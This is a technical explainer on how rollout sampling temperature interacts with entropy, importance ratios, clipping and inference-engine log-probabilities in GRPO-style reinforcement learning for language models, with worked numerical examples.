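# Rollout Sampling Temperature as an Exploration Control in Language-Model Reinforcement Learning

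## Temperature, rollouts and entropy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods train a model using scores on its own attempts instead of examples to copy. They have become the standard way to strengthen reasoning in language models. The model generates several complete answers to a problem, called rollouts. A checker scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. When the checker is a fixed rule, such as a comparison with the known solution, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

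A model in this kind of training can learn only from answers it generates, so training can't reinforce a right idea that appears in no rollout. The variety of the rollouts therefore matters a great deal. The simplest way to control it is the sampling temperature, τ, a number that sets how random each choice of token (a word or piece of a word) is. Engineers have mostly picked one value and kept it fixed. Nearly all the experiments with alternatives date from 2025 and 2026, and most use small models and mathematics problems.

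### One training step

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Each step begins by sampling a group of G rollouts for each prompt, all at one temperature (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*). The checker then gives each rollout a score r, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

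Next comes the advantage, which measures how a rollout did against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If two out of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantage.

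Trainers usually squeeze several updates out of one batch of rollouts, because generating them is expensive. As Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, explain, the trainer splits the batch into mini-batches and changes the weights once for each. After the first change, the remaining rollouts come from a policy that no longer exists. The importance ratio corrects for this. It is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that the trainer takes to have sampled it:

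w = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

The objective for each token is then the smaller of w·A and clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, where the clip function holds w between the two bounds. GRPO inherits this device from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Its effect is that a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once w passes 1 + ε, and a token with negative advantage stops once w drops below 1 − ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token that started at probability 0.01 can climb to 0.012 before clipping removes its gradient. A token that started at 0.90 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper bound never touches it. (Whether the probabilities in the ratio include the temperature is a separate choice, with consequences of its own.)

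If all eight rollouts are correct, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The same happens if all eight are wrong. In both cases, the computation used to generate the rollouts is wasted. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, therefore requires the number of correct rollouts to be strictly between 0 and G. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its statement of DAPO's objective.

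If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures is 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ. For G = 8, this is 99% when p is 0.5 and 57% when p is 0.9. It falls to 8% when p is 0.99 or 0.01, so very easy and very hard prompts are nearly useless for training.

### What the temperature does

At each position in a response the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities, and the temperature divides them first:

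pᵢ(τ) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1, the tempered distribution is the policy's own distribution. It is flatter when τ is above 1 and sharper when τ is below 1, but the ranking of the tokens never changes. An equivalent method, useful for hand calculation, is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to sum to 1.

Entropy puts a number on the uncertainty that remains:

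H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token is certain and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Researchers report entropy averaged over the token positions in many rollouts.

Take a position at which only three tokens are possible.

| | τ = 0.6 | τ = 1 | τ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.978 | 0.900 | 0.811 |
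| Second token | 0.021 | 0.090 | 0.157 |
| Third token | 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

Raising τ from 1 to 1.4 lowers the first token's probability by about a tenth of its value and more than triples the third token's probability.

That entropy rises here is no accident of the numbers. Write β for 1/τ and Z for the sum in the softmax's denominator. Since log pᵢ = βzᵢ − log Z, the entropy is H = log Z − β·E[z], where E[z] is the mean logit under the tempered distribution. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is E[z], and the derivative of E[z] is the variance of the logits, Var(z). So dH/dβ = E[z] − E[z] − β·Var(z) = −β·Var(z). Because dβ/dτ = −1/τ², the chain rule gives

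dH/dτ = Var(z) / τ³

with the variance again under the tempered distribution. A variance is never negative, so entropy never falls as τ rises, and it stays level only if the logits are all equal to begin with.

The formula also gives the size of the effect. In the example, entropy rises by about 0.62 nats per unit of temperature at τ = 1 and about 0.45 at τ = 1.4. If the three probabilities were 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001 instead, the rate at τ = 1 would be about 0.05, so a small increase in temperature hardly changes the entropy of a policy that has become nearly deterministic.

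Yang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for using temperature rather than another way of adding noise. Among all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy, a tempered one has the highest entropy. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The result holds token by token and does not imply that the resulting text is good.

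That gap matters for mixed groups, because raising the temperature can make them more or less common. Suppose that a response succeeds or fails on a single choice, the one in the table. If the third token is the right one, raising τ from 1 to 1.4 increases the chance that a group of eight is mixed from 8% to 23%. If the first token is the right one, the chance rises from 57% to 81%. But real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each one is an opportunity for a mistake. Suppose now that a response passes through 100 such positions and fails if the third token is sampled at any of them. The same increase in τ then lowers a rollout's success rate from 37% to under 4%, and the chance of a mixed group from 97% to about 26%. Real positions are neither independent nor alike, but this toy calculation shows why raising the temperature does not reliably produce more mixed groups to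 learn from.

### Why entropy falls during training

Temperature sets the randomness of the samples for a given policy. Training changes the policy and, without intervention, usually makes it more certain. In the reference study, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding. They define entropy on the policy's softmax at τ = 1. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came within the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, both figures were above 90%. Researchers call this rapid fall in entropy "entropy collapse". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, records a similar decline in a search agent, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over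 250 steps.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall with a covariance. For a simplified policy in which every logit is a free parameter, one step of policy gradient with learning rate η changes the entropy at a position by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a), π(a)·A(a) )

where a ranges over the possible tokens. If the tokens that the policy already favours are also the ones with high advantage, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If rare tokens turn out to have the high advantage, entropy rises.

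If the first of the three tokens is correct and earns reward 1, while the others earn 0, the formula gives a fall in entropy of about 0.036η. If the third is correct instead, entropy rises by about 0.0023η, roughly a sixteenth as much, because the policy rarely samples that token. A model that starts out reasonably good at a task is in the first situation far more often than the second.

To test the account, Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with fresh rollouts for every update and no clipping. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. It also varied widely across tokens. At the first training step, the mean over all tokens was 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026)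 has since derived a more general version of the result without the free-parameter assumption. It reduces to much the same expression when updates to one token don't affect the others.

The other result of Cui and colleagues is an empirical curve linking validation performance R to entropy:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, and three training algorithms gave the same curve. A fit to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. When entropy reaches zero, the curve stops at R = b − a, which would be a performance ceiling that researchers could calculate early in a run. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains performance by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left. They add that the pattern may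 not be universal, since other groups saw entropy behave differently with other models or data.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) accepts the curve fitted by Cui and colleagues and adds that low entropy also limits the size of the policy gradient, so updates shrink as the policy sharpens. Jin and colleagues dispute the idea that models trade entropy for accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an extra loss term that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its value before training. After an initial dip, entropy hovered around that value, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of the run without the term. This result doesn't contradict the curve, which Cui and colleagues claimed only for runs without intervention on entropy, but it weakens the interpretation of the curve as a trade. In an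 ordinary run, entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then level off, and a smooth curve can link two such quantities even if a gain in one doesn't require a loss of the other.

Entropy may matter more during training than at the end. Petrenko and colleagues found that a run's accumulated entropy up to a given checkpoint correlated positively with test accuracy, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps reached about the same accuracy. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), plain GRPO's test score stopped improving at around step 175, just as its entropy ran out, while a method that kept entropy stable continued to improve. These results suggest that variety is useful while there is still something to find. They don't prove this, because the methods that preserve entropy also change other parts of the update, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats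 whether entropy directly affects performance at all as an open question.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* also reports that the covariance prediction contradicts the paper's own observations, in which clipping and entropy clearly interact. The two may be compatible, because the formula contains no clipping and Cui and colleagues checked it in a set-up without any. Clipping does affect entropy when it is used. Jin and colleagues raised the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28, and entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. More updates per batch amplified whichever trend the clipping bounds had set. Petrenko and colleagues show that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits (the bfloat16 format) speeds up entropy collapse, because it biases the importance ratio upwards, so that the upper bound takes effect sooner and the lower bound later.

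Papers also disagree about which tokens cause entropy to fall. Jin and colleagues attribute the fall to tokens with positive advantage in general. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it only to tokens in correct answers to which the model already gave a very high probability; when training skipped them, entropy rose in all three models. The second view fits the covariance formula better, because a high probability combined with a positive advantage makes the covariance large.

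### Changing the samples or changing the loss

The extra term Jin and colleagues used is an adaptive form of the entropy bonus, the classical remedy in reinforcement learning. An entropy bonus subtracts α·H from the loss, so every update pushes the policy towards a flatter distribution. A KL penalty adds β·KL(π‖π_ref) to the loss, which pulls the policy back towards π_ref, a frozen reference model that is usually the starting point of training. Both terms act directly on the weights, and neither depends on whether a particular answer was right.

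Temperature changes the rollouts used to compute the loss, but not the loss function itself. At τ = 1.4, the third token in the example appears about three times as often as at τ = 1. The ordinary reward signal then makes that token more probable if it leads to correct answers and less probable if it doesn't. Raising τ immediately increases the entropy of the tempered distribution, from which the rollouts are sampled. The entropy of the policy at τ = 1 changes only through training on those rollouts, and it may well continue to fall.

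The loss terms worked poorly when Cui and colleagues tested them. Bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but was no more accurate than the other settings. The KL penalty also kept entropy stable, but it reduced accuracy. Jin and colleagues got a better result from the bonus using a different base model and a coefficient that adjusts itself during the run, so the bonus may have failed in the earlier tests mostly because it is hard to tune. Dang and colleagues favor temperature because it acts on the sampling distribution directly and transparently. That description is fair, but a transparent effect on the samples does not guarantee control over the policy.

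### Pass@k

Average accuracy is a poor gauge of exploration, because a model can raise it by becoming more consistent on problems that it could already solve. The usual complement is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If p is the model's success rate on a given prompt, then

pass@k = average over prompts of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For large k, this mostly counts the prompts on which p is not close to zero. Yang and colleagues give the example of k = 64, where a success rate of 0.0695 is enough for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer.

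Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, so its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. Another model solves each problem 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is 40% but its pass@64 is almost 100%. The second model is better placed for further training, because a hard prompt produces no update unless its group of rollouts contains at least one correct one. If each rollout is correct with probability p, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ, which is pass@k with k equal to the group size G.

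When entropy collapses, pass@1 typically rises above that of the base model while pass@k worsens. Entropy is only loosely related to pass@k, however. In the training runs of Jin and colleagues, the rank correlation between entropy and pass@64 was 0.46 to 0.59 on three mathematics benchmarks, while the correlation between entropy and average accuracy on the same benchmarks was −0.15 to 0.09. The correlation with pass@64 was weaker on the AIME problems and negative on coding and instruction-following tests. Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature used in evaluation, so two pass@k figures are comparable only if that temperature matches. It can differ from the training temperature. Cui and colleagues, for example, generated their rollouts at 1 and evaluated on AIME at 0.6.

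## How rollout temperature interacts with the importance ratio and clipping

If the rollouts are sampled at τ = 1, there is only one way to calculate the importance ratio. At any other temperature, a trainer can apply τ to both probabilities in the ratio, to just one, or to neither, and this choice determines which tokens receive a gradient and how large it is.

In the three-token example from the previous section, the probabilities are 0.900, 0.090 and 0.010 at τ = 1 and 0.811, 0.157 and 0.033 at τ = 1.4. The table gives each token's ratio before the first weight update, when the current and old policies are still identical. The names are descriptive, not standard.

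| Set-up | Old policy (below the line) | Current policy (above the line) | Starting ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | τ = 1.4 | τ = 1.4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Untempered | τ = 1 | τ = 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mixed | τ = 1.4 | τ = 1 | 1.11, 0.57, 0.31 |

### The matched ratio

TRL, Hugging Face's library for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, uses the matched ratio. During training, its GRPO trainer (*grpo_trainer.py*) divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing any log-probability. A comment on that line links to a guide to implementing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with PPO. The guide reconstructs OpenAI's early RLHF code, so the practice is older than GRPO. Dang and colleagues also optimise the policy at the temperature that produced the rollouts, but their temperature changes from step to step.

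Dividing the logits changes the gradient. The logarithm of a tempered probability is

log π(a; τ) = zₐ/τ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

and its derivative with respect to the logit of token j is

∂ log π(a; τ)/∂zⱼ = (1/τ) · (1[a = j] − π(j; τ))

where 1[a = j] is 1 if j is the sampled token and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the ordinary softmax gradient, evaluated on the tempered distribution. The factor 1/τ in front comes from the division. If the sampler draws the third token, the gradient on that token's own logit is 0.99 at τ = 1 and (1 − 0.033)/1.4 = 0.69 at τ = 1.4.

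In this set-up, training at a fixed temperature of τ = 1.4 can eventually reach every sampling distribution that training at τ = 1 can reach, including one with almost no entropy. The network can scale up its last layer to multiply all its logits by τ, which cancels the effect of sampling at τ and restores the distribution it had at τ = 1 before the scaling. A constant high temperature therefore can't be relied on to keep a model exploring unless the run ends before the logits have grown enough to compensate.

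The temperature does change the starting point, because the first rollouts come from a flatter distribution. It also changes the step size. Let u = z/τ be the divided logits, which determine the samples. A gradient step on z with learning rate η moves u by η/τ² times the gradient with respect to u. One factor of 1/τ comes from the derivative above and the other from converting a change in z into a change in u. This multiplies the effective learning rate by 0.51 at τ = 1.4 and by 2.8 at τ = 0.6. The effect is milder with AdamW, TRL's default optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This roughly cancels one of the two factors, so the multiplier at τ = 1.4 is about 0.71.

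This calculation treats the logits as free parameters, but in a real network they depend on shared weights. It still suggests that training at a fixed temperature of 1.4 is close to training at τ = 1 from a flattened copy of the model with a smaller learning rate. An experiment that compares several fixed temperatures at one learning rate is therefore partly comparing effective step sizes.

The cancellation works only while τ stays constant. Logits learned at τ = 1 are too small for τ = 1.4, so raising the temperature halfway through a run flattens the sampling distribution again, at least for a while. The cancellation also fails when the temperature varies within a response, because no single scaling of the logits can undo several temperatures.

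With a matched ratio, training optimises the tempered distribution, and the policy at τ = 1 is a by-product. If a run at τ = 1.4 ends with tempered probabilities of 0.900, 0.090 and 0.010, evaluating the model at τ = 1 gives 0.960, 0.038 and 0.002, a sharper policy than the one that training optimised. Temperature also affects the logged entropy. TRL computes entropy from the logits after dividing them by τ, so for the policy in the table it would report 0.57 nats at τ = 1.4 and 0.36 nats at τ = 1. A hotter run may therefore show higher entropy entirely because of how entropy is measured.

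Hugging Face's TRL code passes the temperature to the sampler once, when it creates the trainer, but the training pass reads the trainer's own copy each time. A script that changed only that copy during a run would leave the sampler at the old temperature, so sampling and training would use different temperatures without an error message.

### Temperature and the clipping bounds

With the matched ratio, clipping limits how far the tempered probability can move. For a rare token, the tempered probability is roughly proportional to the untempered one raised to the power 1/τ, because a change in such a small probability hardly affects the normalising sum. At τ = 1.4, an upper bound of 1.2 on the ratio therefore lets the untempered probability rise by a factor of about 1.2^1.4 ≈ 1.29. A token with an untempered probability of 0.010 can reach about 0.013 before it loses its gradient, compared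 with 0.012 at τ = 1.

DAPO achieves a very similar effect by changing the clip. It replaces the single margin ε with ε_low and a larger ε_high. Yang and colleagues explain that this loosens the limit on probability increases to encourage exploration. The raised upper bound is usually 1.28. TRL also supports separate margins, but it keeps them equal unless the user sets the upper one.

Although 1.28 and 1.29 are nearly equal, DAPO's change and a higher temperature have different effects. Temperature also loosens the lower bound, which DAPO leaves unchanged. A floor of 0.8 at τ = 1.4 corresponds to 0.8^1.4 = 0.73 at τ = 1, so the probabilities of rare tokens in failed answers can fall further before clipping stops them. Moreover, temperature loosens the limits only for probabilities measured at τ = 1. The rollouts are sampled from the tempered distribution, where the upper limit is still 1.2.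 DAPO's change therefore lets the probability of sampling a rare token grow by up to 28% per batch of rollouts, compared with 20% when only the temperature is raised.

For a common token such as the first, the upper bound has no effect at τ = 1, because 1.2 × 0.900 = 1.08 is above 1. At τ = 1.4, the token's tempered probability is 0.811, so clipping can stop its rise at 1.2 × 0.811 = 0.973. This happens very late, however, because if the other two tokens shrink in proportion, the untempered probability has by then risen from 0.900 to 0.994.

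A lower rollout temperature tightens the effective clipping bounds. At τ = 0.6, bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 on the tempered ratio correspond to bounds of about 0.87 and 1.12 on a rare token's ratio at τ = 1.

### The untempered ratio

A trainer that doesn't apply the temperature after sampling recomputes both probabilities at τ = 1. EasyDeL, a JAX training library, may be an example. Its GRPO function for per-token log-probabilities doesn't divide the model's logits by a temperature. This is harmless if users sample at τ = 1 or if other code does the scaling.

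Every ratio starts at 1, so a monitoring dashboard would show nothing unusual. But the tokens come from the tempered distribution q, and the gradient belongs to the untempered policy p. The expected update is

E_q[A · ∇log p] = E_p[(q/p) · A · ∇log p]

Yang and colleagues describe the factor q/p as an extra weight that tempered sampling implicitly adds to the advantage. In the example, the factor is 0.90 for the first token, 1.74 for the second and 3.26 for the third. Clipping can't remove this bias because it compares the current p with the earlier p and doesn't use q.

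How much harm this does depends on the advantages. Let Aⱼ be the average advantage of rollouts that choose token j at a given position, and let Ā be the average over all the choices, weighted by q. For the first update, the expected gradient on the logit of token j works out as

qⱼ(Aⱼ − Ā) + Ā(qⱼ − pⱼ)

The first term is the learning signal. It raises the probability of tokens that do better than average and lowers the probability of the others. The matched ratio gives exactly this term, divided by τ. The second term appears only when the temperatures differ, and it does not depend on which token is better. It pulls the policy towards the sampler's distribution if Ā is positive and pushes the policy away from it if Ā is negative.

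In GRPO the advantages of a group sum to zero, so Ā and the second term are both close to zero at the first token of a response. At later positions they may not be. If every continuation of a partial answer succeeds, the choice of the next token doesn't affect the reward, so the correct gradient is zero. But these rollouts have positive advantages, and with τ = 1.4 the three logits receive gradients proportional to −0.089, +0.067 and +0.023, which make the policy flatter. If every continuation fails, the signs reverse and the policy becomes sharper. The two effects partly offset each other over a batch, but they act in different contexts and may not cancel completely.

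### Training on temperature mismatch alone

An experiment in *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong the second term can be when nothing offsets it. The method, Self-evolving Post-Training (SePT), uses no reward or checker. The model answers mathematics problems at a low temperature τ_s, and ordinary supervised training at τ_t = 1 then makes those answers more probable. The updated model generates the next batch. In the notation above, every answer, right or wrong, has an advantage of 1.

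If the two temperatures are equal, the expected gradient is zero, because the average of ∇log π over a policy's own samples is always zero. If the sampler is colder, the loss is lowest when the policy at τ_t matches the old policy at τ_s. At that minimum, the gap between any two logits is τ_t/τ_s times its original size, so the tokens keep their ranking. If one round of training ran to convergence, sampling at 0.6 would multiply the gaps by 1.67 and raise the probability of the first token in the example from 0.900 to 0.978.

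Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with six mathematics benchmarks. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1 over the first two epochs and kept it at 1 for the third. For comparison, they ran GRPO at τ = 1 with a checker and eight rollouts per problem, whereas SePT used one rollout per problem.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.7 | 61.0 |
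| Self-training, equal temperatures | 19.3 | 64.3 |
| Self-training, colder sampling (SePT) | 39.5 | 67.9 |
| GRPO with a checker | 43.8 | 71.6 |

The comparison slightly overstates SePT's improvement in pass@1. Li and colleagues evaluated the untrained model at the single temperature that gave the best average over pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32. Their temperature sweep shows that a lower temperature would have given a higher pass@1, so some of the 17-point gain is available without training. The rise in pass@32 is harder to explain this way, because lowering the temperature usually reduces pass@32.

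Training can also produce such a gain without a temperature gap. Li and colleagues compared SePT with a method that samples at τ = 1 and directly minimises entropy. On the same model, the average over the three pass@k measures was 43.7 without training, 51.3 with entropy minimisation and 55.0 with SePT. Most of the benefit seems to come from sharpening this particular model. Other models had less to gain. After SePT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at about 37% on pass@1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse than before.

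These results suggest that in reinforcement learning with the untempered ratio, when rollouts are sampled at τ = 0.6 and the loss uses τ = 1, part of any improvement may be sharpening that would have happened without the checker. GRPO's negative advantages counteract some of this sharpening. A method that trains only on correct answers has nothing to counteract it and is much closer to SePT. Sampling above τ = 1 shifts the model in the opposite direction, and Li and colleagues argue from the same theory that this would make it more random and worse at reasoning.

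### The mixed ratio

The mixed ratio arises easily because many trainers generate rollouts with a separate inference engine that returns a log-probability for each sampled token. Computing the ratio's denominator from that log-probability saves a second pass through the model. If the engine's log-probabilities include the temperature and the trainer's don't, the ratios start at 1.11, 0.57 and 0.31, as in the table.

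With clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, the third token's gradient depends on the sign of A. In a successful answer, A is positive and the smaller of 0.31·A and 0.8·A is 0.31·A, so the token receives a gradient with 31% of its usual weight. In a failed answer, A is negative, so the smaller value is 0.8·A, which is a constant, and the gradient is zero. The second token, with a ratio of 0.57, also receives a reduced gradient in a successful answer and none in a failed one.

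In successful answers, the third token's weight of 0.31 is correct, because it compensates for the sampler drawing that token 3.26 times as often as the policy would. The token should get the same weight in failed answers, but clipping removes its gradient entirely. Correct answers can therefore raise the probability of rare tokens, but wrong answers never directly lower it. If a rare token is a mistake 99 times out of 100, only the one correct case updates the model on that token. At positions like the one in the example, clipping drops 19% of the tokens in failed answers, while the first token keeps its full penalty, with a weight of 1.11.

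The upper bound is also too high. It lets the third token's untempered probability rise to 1.2 × 0.033 = 0.039, almost four times its current value, when the correct limit is 0.012. The clip therefore does practically nothing to prevent large increases.

Sampling at τ = 0.6 reverses the pattern and is more dangerous. The ratios start at 0.92, 4.3 and 18.5. In correct answers, rare tokens start with ratios above the clipping limit of 1.2, so they receive no gradient. In wrong answers, the objective uses the unclipped value because it is smaller, so the third token receives 18.5 times its usual penalty. That token is rarely sampled at this temperature, but when it is, it can dominate the gradient of a mini-batch.

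### What the inference engine returns

The widely used engine vLLM can produce the opposite error. According to vLLM's *v1 guide*, version 1 by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature scaling and penalties. Users who want the values after these adjustments have to set the logprobs-mode option to "processed_logprobs".

A trainer that divides its own logits by τ = 1.4 but takes vLLM's default values as the old probabilities gets ratios of 0.90, 1.74 and 3.26. The rare tokens in successful answers then contribute no gradient, because their ratios exceed the upper clipping bound. The same tokens receive up to 3.26 times the usual penalty in failed answers. Training therefore discourages the unusual solutions that the higher temperature was meant to find.

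This default caused trouble when engineers moved PipelineRL, a reinforcement learning framework, from version 0 of vLLM to version 1. *vLLM V0 to V1*, their account of the migration, explains that PipelineRL needed log-probabilities from the distribution the sampler used but received raw ones. Changing the option removed an obvious offset in the average log-probability, but the training curves still differed from the earlier reference run because there were other faults. The engineers write that they were at first too quick to suspect the training objective. They advise ruling out errors in the inference engine's behaviour before adding mathematical corrections for a mismatch.

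A temperature error is fairly easy to detect before the first weight update, when the trainer and the engine should compute the same log-probability for every token. If one of them omits τ = 1.4, the average difference in log-probability on sampled tokens equals the KL divergence between the two distributions. In the example, this average is 0.041 nats per token, always in the same direction.

Smaller differences between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities remain even when both use the same temperature. Dang and colleagues note that many pipelines generate rollouts with lower-precision models to save time. In the forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user compared vLLM with Hugging Face's software at a temperature of 0.7 and reported that GRPO's convergence was quite sensitive to the differences. This is one user's observation without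 a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with Petrenko and colleagues' finding that rounding errors alone can bias the importance ratio.

### The variance of a full correction

In principle, a trainer can sample at any temperature and still optimise the policy at τ = 1, by giving each sample the weight p/q. The average update is then the correct one. The difficulty is noise, and Yang and colleagues calculate how much of it temperature adds. Their measure is the average squared weight under the sampler. For a single token with untempered probabilities pᵢ, it is

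E_q[(p/q)²] = Σᵢ pᵢ^(2 − 1/τ) · Σᵢ pᵢ^(1/τ)

This factor provably has its minimum, 1, at τ = 1 and never decreases as the temperature moves away from 1 in either direction. In the example at τ = 1.4, the factor is 0.921 × 1.144 = 1.054.

The 5.4% excess compounds because the weight of a complete response is the product of its tokens' weights. Over 1,000 independent tokens like this one, the factor is 1.054¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁵². No batch of rollouts could average out that much noise. Most tokens in a real response are far more predictable than this one. For a token with probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, the factor is only 1.006, but it still grows to nearly 500 over 1,000 tokens.

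The formula also shows that cold sampling is worse than hot sampling. A cold sampler almost never draws some tokens that are still possible under the policy, and when it does, they need enormous weights. Replacing 1/τ with 2 − 1/τ swaps the two sums, so τ = 0.6 has the same factor as τ = 3, which is 1.40 per token in the example. At τ = 0.5 the first sum equals the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000.

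GRPO avoids the explosion because it uses a separate ratio for each token and doesn't multiply them together. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a variant, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), that instead computes one importance weight for each sequence, which combines the mismatch from all its tokens.

### Truncated importance sampling

The practical compromise is truncated importance sampling (TIS), which caps the weight. Yao and colleagues (2025) discuss the underlying problem in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, and Yang and colleagues apply the correction to temperature. Their objective has two separate factors in front of the advantage:

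min(π_old/π_samp, C) · (π_new/π_old) · A

Here π_samp is the tempered distribution that produced the rollout, C is the cap, and π_old and π_new are computed at τ = 1. The first factor corrects for the sampler and stays constant during the update. The second is the ordinary importance ratio, which starts at 1.

The product of the two factors, without the cap, is the mixed ratio. Keeping them separate lets the trainer clip only the second factor, so the third token in a failed answer now receives its proper 31% weight instead of zero. TRL has a similar correction for vLLM rollouts, where users can set the cap and choose whether to truncate the weights of individual tokens or mask those tokens.

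The cap introduces a bias whose size depends on whether the temperature is above or below 1. At τ = 1.4, the largest weight in the example is 1.11, so a cap of 2 has no effect. At τ = 0.6, the weights are 0.92, 4.3 and 18.5, and the cap cuts the last two to 2. This reduces the variance of the weights from 0.40 to 0.02, but the update then weights the second token as if its probability were 0.042 instead of 0.090, and the third as if it were 0.001 instead of 0.010. A policy can't keep any variety without these tokens, so truncation with a cold sampler leaves much of the sharpening bias in place.

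Yang and colleagues define the weight over a complete response, and sampling at a high temperature makes most of these weights tiny. In the example, the logarithm of the weight averages −0.041 per token, so a typical response of 1,000 such tokens has a weight of about e⁻⁴¹. A cap limits the few very large weights but doesn't raise the small ones, so nearly all rollouts would contribute almost nothing to the update.

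Per-token weights stay in a sensible range but correct less, because they adjust for the choice of the current token and not for the tokens before it. In the previous section's toy case of 100 risky positions, far more responses have gone wrong by the end at τ = 1.4 than at τ = 1, and per-token weights don't correct for that difference. The model still trains mostly on contexts that it would produce less often at τ = 1. This may be desirable for exploration, but the result is a biased estimate of the policy gradient at τ = 1.

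A drawback of a perfect correction is that a higher temperature could no longer favour unusual tokens on average, because the expected update for a given set of advantages would be the same as when sampling at τ = 1. A higher temperature could still help by making a rare success appear more often, though with a smaller weight each time.

### Top-p and top-k truncation

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

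The effect of top-p depends on the temperature, because engines normally apply temperature before top-p. With p = 0.95 and τ = 1.4, the first two tokens in the example have a combined probability of 0.967, so the sampler excludes the third and draws the first two with probabilities of 0.838 and 0.162. At τ = 0.6, the first token alone passes the threshold, so sampling becomes deterministic at that position. Lowering the temperature with top-p on can therefore remove far more variety than lowering it without top-p.

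TRL applies top-p and top-k during sampling, but its training pass applies only the temperature. The ratios still start at 1, and the mismatch is a milder version of the one caused by an untempered ratio. Training changes the probability of a token that these filters exclude, even though no rollout has tested it. The token loses probability on paths that usually succeed, while on paths that usually fail, the penalty on the sampled tokens pushes probability towards it.

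Importance weights can't make up for tokens that are never sampled, because the weight p/q requires q to be above zero. They can correct the rescaling of the tokens that remain, which is usually small. If the engine returns log-probabilities from after truncation and the trainer uses the full distribution at the same temperature, the ratio for both remaining tokens is 0.967, well inside the clipping bounds. But the product over 1,000 such positions would be about e⁻³³, so an algorithm that multiplies the ratios would give the sequence almost no weight.

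One small test found no effect on reward from computing log-probabilities after top-k and top-p filtering instead of before it. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, the developers of prime-rl, another training framework, reported lower rewards after a vLLM update. The new version computed processed log-probabilities after filtering, whereas their own code had taken them directly after temperature scaling. Switching back did not change the reward curve, and the lower rewards came from a bug in how their trainer loaded checkpoints. The test was a text-reversal task that takes about six minutes on two graphics cards, which is too short to show whether a small bias builds up over a long run.

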